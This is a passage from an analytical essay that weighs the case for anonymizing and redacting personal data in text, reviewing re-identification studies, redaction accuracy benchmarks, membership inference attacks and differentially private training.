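However, it tests safety only against the attacks that the team thought of. Thaine's post quotes a headline about researchers who re-identified patient records "with 95% accuracy". The source is probably *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, in which an algorithm matched people's activity on some days of the week to their activity on others. Few publishers would have listed walking habits as a quasi-identifier. With the help of demographic data, the algorithm correctly matched 94.9% of adults in a US health survey. With only age and sex, it matched 32.0%. An attacker would need earlier activity data with names attached, which is a less remote prospect now that people wear fitness trackers.

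Experts have split along this line. In *The Anonymization Debate Should Be About Risk, Not Perfection*, published in Communications of the ACM, the law scholars Ira Rubinstein and Woodrow Hartzog call the two camps pragmatists and formalists. Pragmatists point to the low success rates of attacks on properly prepared data. Formalists reply that such measurements "promote a false sense of security" because they assume an unrealistically limited attacker. Rubinstein and Hartzog prefer to treat anonymization like data security, which nobody expects to be perfect, and to combine it with access controls and legal penalties.

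The pragmatists have a good practical argument. El Emam and colleagues warn that if the law stops recognizing de-identification, hospitals will have less reason to de-identify data and will share more of it with names attached. Ordinary breaches would then do more harm, and they are common. Large breaches exposed the records of more than 7.8 million American patients in the 15 months to the end of 2010. Thaine's position seems right for a table of hospital visits behind access controls, because the measured risk is low and the alternative is often worse.

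### Why text is harder

However, Thaine's company sells software for text, which the review doesn't cover. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* points out that none of the review's six attacks on health data involved clinical notes. Text has no columns, and any phrase may be a quasi-identifier, so a publisher can't simply list the quasi-identifiers and count how often each combination occurs. Papadopoulou (2023) cites legal research that found complete anonymization of text almost impossible in practice, unless someone radically alters the content or deletes the original document.

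Thaine had already described part of this problem before writing her defence. In *Reasoning about unstructured data de-identification*, Thaine and Penn (2020) consider what an attacker can learn from writing style alone. They draw on research in authorship attribution, which tries to work out which of several people wrote a text, and author profiling, which infers traits such as age or gender from writing style. They propose a score for the risk that an attacker with only profiling tools will attribute a message to a particular author within a dataset.

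The reasoning resembles k-anonymity. Suppose the device maker holds messages from 1,000 customers and has removed every identifier from Dana Whitlock's. If her spelling and phrasing suggest a woman in her fifties, and 40 customers fit that description, the risk of identifying her is about one in 40 when the profile is right. If the profile is right only half the time, the risk falls to one in 80. A publisher can calculate this score before releasing the messages, but the score doesn't account for what a message is about. It also assumes that the attacker has no other writing by Whitlock to compare with the message.

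In clinical notes, writing style points to the doctor rather than the patient. Abdalla (2022) found that clinical notes were much easier to match to their writers than the texts in many standard test collections, and argued that de-identification should protect healthcare providers too. Whitlock has less protection than a patient because she wrote her message and is also its subject.

Language models can exploit the content as well as the style. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They removed identifiers with Philter, a standard de-identification program, and trained the language model BERT to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, insurance type and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, and the note's year and month. BERT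 was released in 2018 and has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It predicted sex with more than 99.7% accuracy, and beat chance on all six facts after training on only 1,000 examples.

One experiment tested how well a model could predict a patient's borough from different parts of a medical note. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100, removing identifiers lowered the model's score only from 82.8 to 78.4. The model scored 58.6 using the diagnosis alone, which a publisher can't remove without making the note useless for research.

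In the other experiment, the attacker tried to identify individual patients. The attacker used the six predictions to filter a list of patients, then picked one at random from those who fit. If the true patient was in a group of 30, the pick had a 1 in 30 chance of being right. Accepting more possible values for each fact made the group more likely to include the patient, but also made it larger. At the best setting, the attack succeeded for 0.34% of patients, about 37 times the 0.0091% achieved by always guessing the most common values.

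This rate is low, and the setup favoured the attacker, who had a complete list of the patients and the correct details for each. Some of the clues may also have been identifiers that Philter missed. Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% to the urban population of the United States to estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. To identify that many, an attacker would need a similar list for every hospital, because the same predictions would fit far more people in a larger list. But a real attacker could also use a much stronger model, search the web and look for more than six facts. The experiment shows that de-identified notes still contain information that can help identify patients, but it doesn't establish how often an outsider could use it.

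The 0.34% figure is still a problem for Thaine's 2021 defence. It is more than eight times the 0.04% she treated as the acceptable limit, and the notes had gone through the kind of processing that hospitals use to comply with Safe Harbor. She could answer that these notes were not truly anonymous either, but then Safe Harbor could no longer be her example of anonymization that works. Her defence is stronger if, as HIPAA's expert route suggests, someone measures the risk from a stated attacker against a stated limit before releasing a particular collection of text. That measurement also has to be repeated, because a collection that was safe from BERT may not be safe from current models.

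## The case for redacting personal data first

A company that redacts messages before training a model on them usually won't publish them, so it doesn't have to prove that they are anonymous. Private AI says in *Anonymized Data is Useless*, a blog post that argues against its own title, that anonymizing text for publication has required an expert to calculate the risk of re-identification. The company recommends automatic redaction for a different purpose, data minimization, which means keeping only the personal data that a task requires. Redaction can serve that purpose even if it misses some names, because each name it removes is one fewer for a model or a thief to reveal.

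### Thaine's argument

Thaine points out that many tasks don't require knowing who anyone is. She told PrivacyLabs that a company can judge how well a conversation went by looking at the positive and negative words and ignoring names, ages and social security numbers.

Private AI's example is an email about rescheduling a call. In the redacted version, the sender greets [NAME] and apologises because the recipient's last message landed in the sender's spam folder. The sender is busy at [TIME] tomorrow, offers [TIME] instead and signs off as [NAME]. A reader can still tell that a call is moving, that the sender is polite and that a spam filter made a mistake. Private AI suggests that an email provider could use this to keep the same person's messages out of spam in future, but the provider would need the name to do that. With the redacted text, it could only improve the filter in general. The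 email also contains hardly any quasi-identifiers, unlike Dana Whitlock's message about her age, bakery and insulin pump.

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, provide better evidence. They took 315 real chatbot prompts, each with at least three kinds of personal detail, and had GPT-4o mark the details. A program could replace each detail with a label, make it vaguer ("a city in the U.S." for "New York") or keep it. The program began with the most heavily redacted version of a prompt and restored details step by step until GPT-4o judged the answer as good as the answer to the original prompt.

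For GPT-5, the program could remove 85.7% of the details and make another 8.6% vaguer, so only 5.7% had to stay as they were. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is small enough to run on a user's own device, 69.7% had to stay. This pattern suits redaction because the large models that companies usually reach over the internet need the fewest details. Two other models, both weak by current standards, tried to guess the removed details from the rest of the prompt and recovered only 5.1% in one collection of prompts and 7.7% in the other.

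However, the program finds the minimum only by comparing answers, so the chatbot has to receive the original prompt first. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to choose in advance what to remove, the models usually kept more than necessary. The study therefore supports Thaine's premise that most personal details are dispensable. But some are essential, as the insulin pump is to Whitlock's complaint, and the study also shows that deciding which ones a task needs is difficult.

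The second step in Thaine's argument is that a model can't memorize what was never in its training data. This is true for any training method and any way of questioning the model. But it covers only the details that the software has removed. The model could still memorize that a 58-year-old baker in Port Ansel uses an insulin pump if those details were left in. Redacting a company's messages also doesn't affect what a ready-made model learned before the company fine-tuned it.

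The third step concerns companies that run a model on their own computers and assume this protects privacy. Thaine told The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast that this is "very, very untrue" if the company fine-tunes the model on personal data, because the model then needs the same access controls as the data. Suppose the device maker lets only its medical staff open customers' health questionnaires, then fine-tunes a model on them for the whole company. Someone in sales could extract a customer's answers by questioning the model. The company can't separate the records by employee, as it could in a database, because all the training examples have shaped the same set of parameters. It would have to restrict the whole model as tightly as the most sensitive record used in training, or remove the sensitive details before training.

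This is the most practical part of Thaine's case, and it holds even if redaction is imperfect. But by the same reasoning, a model trained on text with some names left in still needs some of those controls.

### How redaction and replacement work

Redaction software first has to find the personal details. Older programs look for fixed patterns, such as 16 digits in a row for a credit card number. In a white paper, Private AI (2023) describes a phone transcript in which this method fails because the customer reads out the card number four digits at a time and the agent speaks in between. Names such as Paris and June are harder still, since Paris can also be a city and June a month. Private AI therefore uses a model that classifies words by their context.

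*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests redaction methods on 100 invented résumés. Fixed patterns and a search for the applicant's name caught 88.9% of the personal details. All 100 misses were names of referees, which couldn't be given to the program in advance. Three designs that added a context-based name detector caught every personal detail. The fastest took about 13 milliseconds per résumé, compared with about nine seconds for a language model's reply. The résumés were short, shared one layout and used only five referees' names, so the perfect score is little evidence of how these tools handle ordinary text.

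Once the software has found the details, it replaces them with labels or substitutes. Numbered labels keep people distinct, so Whitlock might become [PERSON_1] and her pharmacist [PERSON_2]. A company can do this before training a model or before sending a prompt to an outside one. With a prompt, it can keep a list of which label stands for which name and put the real names back into the reply. Rappler (2024) reported from an MIT conference that Thaine describes her product as a "PII firewall" for both uses, where PII stands for personally identifiable information.

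Thaine prefers realistic substitutes to labels such as [NAME], partly because models learn better from natural sentences. Substitutes also help hide the names the software misses. Suppose it finds 95 of the 100 names in a batch of messages. If it replaces them with [NAME], the only names left are the five real ones, but if it replaces them with invented names, a reader sees 100 names and has no obvious way to tell which five are real.

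Private AI's white paper calls telling real details from invented ones "nearly impossible" but reports no test of this. It is probably difficult for a stranger who sees only the messages. But an acquaintance who searches for "Dana Whitlock" will still find her, and is unlikely to think the software invented a name that happens to match a baker in Port Ansel. An attacker could also compare the names with a local business directory.

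Thaine argues that people underrate this method because of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. She told PrivacyLabs that the law treats pseudonymisation as less secure than anonymisation because it assumes a link between the substitutes and the original data. Deleting that link, she said, makes re-identification much harder. The GDPR's definition of pseudonymisation, in Article 4(5), does assume such a link.

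However, deleting the link does not by itself make the data anonymous. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, and under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including singling them out. If the firm gives Whitlock a random name and keeps no record of it, but leaves in her age, town and trade, the message is probably still personal data.

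### How much the software misses

On its website, Private AI advertises "99.5%+ Accuracy". According to a footnote, the company calculated this by dividing the number of identifying words its software missed by the total number of words in an internal test. The test covered 268,000 words from more than 50 sources. At exactly 99.5%, the software would have missed 1,340 identifying words.

This measure is flattering because most words don't identify anyone. If 5% of the words in a text are identifying, a program that removes nothing scores 95%. The company doesn't give the share for its test, but at 5% there would be 13,400 identifying words, and 1,340 misses would be one in ten. The real share may be lower. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, counted 3.65% in 3,650 British hospital records. At that rate, the software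 would have missed about one identifying word in seven. The plus sign means the result could be better, but the company doesn't say by how much.

Private AI has itself since criticised this kind of measure. In *How to Properly Benchmark PII Detection Solutions* (2025), the company writes that dividing the number of misses by the total number of words "hides the true performance of the model", and that dividing it by the number of identifying words is more representative. It also emphasises recall, the share of identifying details that the software finds.

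Thaine has made the stronger claim that the software identifies personal data more accurately than people do. She told The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast that the company had seen this repeatedly but would need to commit more resources to publish a paper on it. When Kuo and colleagues compared two clinicians' work on the hospital records, recall was 98.6%. Private AI's software would have to score about 99.95% on the advertised measure to match that on the same records, so "99.5%+" is not enough to support her claim.

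The company's comparisons with competitors don't settle the question either. The comparison in its 2023 white paper used 3,000 words of text and August 2021 versions of competitors' software. Private AI has since assembled a test set of about 45,000 words, and reports in *The Specialization Gap* that its biggest lead was in recall, but it shares the data only with customers and "serious prospects". Armilla AI's *Private AI's PII Redaction Model* (2024) describes an outside assessment that Private AI commissioned and that used some of Private AI's own datasets. Armilla announced that the software had passed in every area but gave no recall figures. Armilla also provides a warranty that compensates customers if the software underperforms, which gives the insurers behind it a reason to care about accuracy, but customers can't calculate a miss rate from the warranty.

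Independent researchers have published recall figures for other tools, but not for Private AI's. Kuo and colleagues compared nine systems on the hospital records. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested a free redaction model for which OpenAI had reported 98% recall on one benchmark. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, tested five systems on artificial documents in 25 languages and graded the personal details in them by sensitivity. Their most sensitive group includes religion, health, criminal offences and dates of birth.

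| Test material | Who or what did the redacting | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (Kuo and colleagues) | A clinician, compared with another clinician | 98.6% |
| Hospital records | Microsoft's Azure service | 95.0% |
| Hospital records | GPT-4 | 92.4% |
| Customer support messages in English (Uppala) | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 84.1% |
| Financial documents in English | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 49.0% |
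| Most sensitive details, 25 languages (Vats and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% |
| Most sensitive details, 25 languages | OpenAI Privacy Filter | 57% |
| Most sensitive details, 25 languages | Microsoft Presidio | 7% |

The three tests used different scoring rules, so their figures are not directly comparable. Uppala counted a detail as found only if the software marked exactly where it began and ended. Vats and colleagues required the right category, so they would count a name that the software removed under the wrong label as a miss, even though no reader could see it.

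Thaine (2025) argues in *Building Privacy into AI* that pattern-based and general-purpose tools are often inaccurate, and the results support this complaint. Presidio, a free tool that combines patterns with a name detector, found 2% of partial mentions such as "J. Smith", while Claude found 84%. The evidence is mixed on Thaine's view that a general language model is unsuited to this task. Azure's specialised service beat GPT-4 on the hospital records, but Claude and GPT-4.1 beat OpenAI's specialised model in the 25-language test.

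A model can also easily achieve high recall by deleting too much. On the hospital records, Llama 3 8B reached 99.0% recall, but fewer than 8% of the words it removed were identifying, and it deleted diagnoses and symptoms.

Even a tool with high recall can leave identifying words in many records. The hospital records contained an average of 4.8 identifying words each. If every record had that number and a tool with 95% recall missed words independently, about 22% of records would keep at least one. Most of the missed words would not name a patient, because only 31 of the 6,901 names in the records belonged to patients. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* reports a similar pattern for a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. Only four of 3,000 emergency department notes still contained a name, and one of those names was a patient's.

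### Redaction and differentially private training

Removing names doesn't prevent membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not always enough*, trained a model on 8,066 de-identified hospital discharge summaries to assign diagnosis codes. In their attack, someone who has a patient's summary removes the identifiers, feeds the text to the model and records its confidence in each of 50 codes. Models tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on. The attacker trains a similar model on other summaries to learn what that confidence looks like.

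Sarkar and colleagues measured the attacker's advantage, which is the share of training records the attack correctly flags minus the share of other records it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 0, and the attack reached 0.47. An attack that flagged 70% of the training records and 23% of the others would have the same advantage.

The attacker must already have the summary, and therefore knows the diagnosis. Learning that the summary was in the training data leaks more only if it reveals something else, for example that everyone in the data attended an addiction clinic. The experiment also didn't compare the model with one trained on unredacted summaries, so it doesn't show whether redaction reduced the risk. Sarkar and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which a similar attack worked about equally well with real names and with substitutes. This is plausible because the attack depends on the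 whole text, and names are a small part of it.

Differentially private training limits this attack directly. If the guarantee covers one patient's summary and δ is negligible, the attacker's advantage can't exceed

(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1 the limit is 0.46, just below what Sarkar and colleagues achieved. At ε = 2 it is 0.76, and at ε = 8 it is above 0.999, which rules out almost nothing. Real attacks usually fall well short of the limit. But Llama 3.2 1B already lost considerable accuracy with private fine-tuning at ε = 8, so a developer can sacrifice accuracy and still get only a weak formal guarantee. Private AI lists private training among methods that "guarantee privacy" without mentioning that the strength of the guarantee depends on ε.

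| | Redaction | Differentially private training |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None for details that the software misses | A mathematical limit, which is weak when ε is large |
| Cost | Milliseconds for a short text, plus checks on accuracy | Control over training, and more computing |
| Usefulness | Little loss if the task doesn't need identities, unless the software deletes too much | Usually lower accuracy |
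| What remains exposed | Missed names, revealing details, writing style and membership | Stored messages, new prompts, and facts that recur in many examples |

Private training and pseudonymised text work better together, although Thaine's decision chart presents them as alternatives. Redaction software is good at finding phone numbers, which private training may fail to protect if a customer repeats them in many messages. The software may not recognise Whitlock's remark about the bakery as identifying, but if the remark appears only once, private training would limit what the model learns from it. Employees and thieves could still read the original messages unless the company deleted them after redaction.
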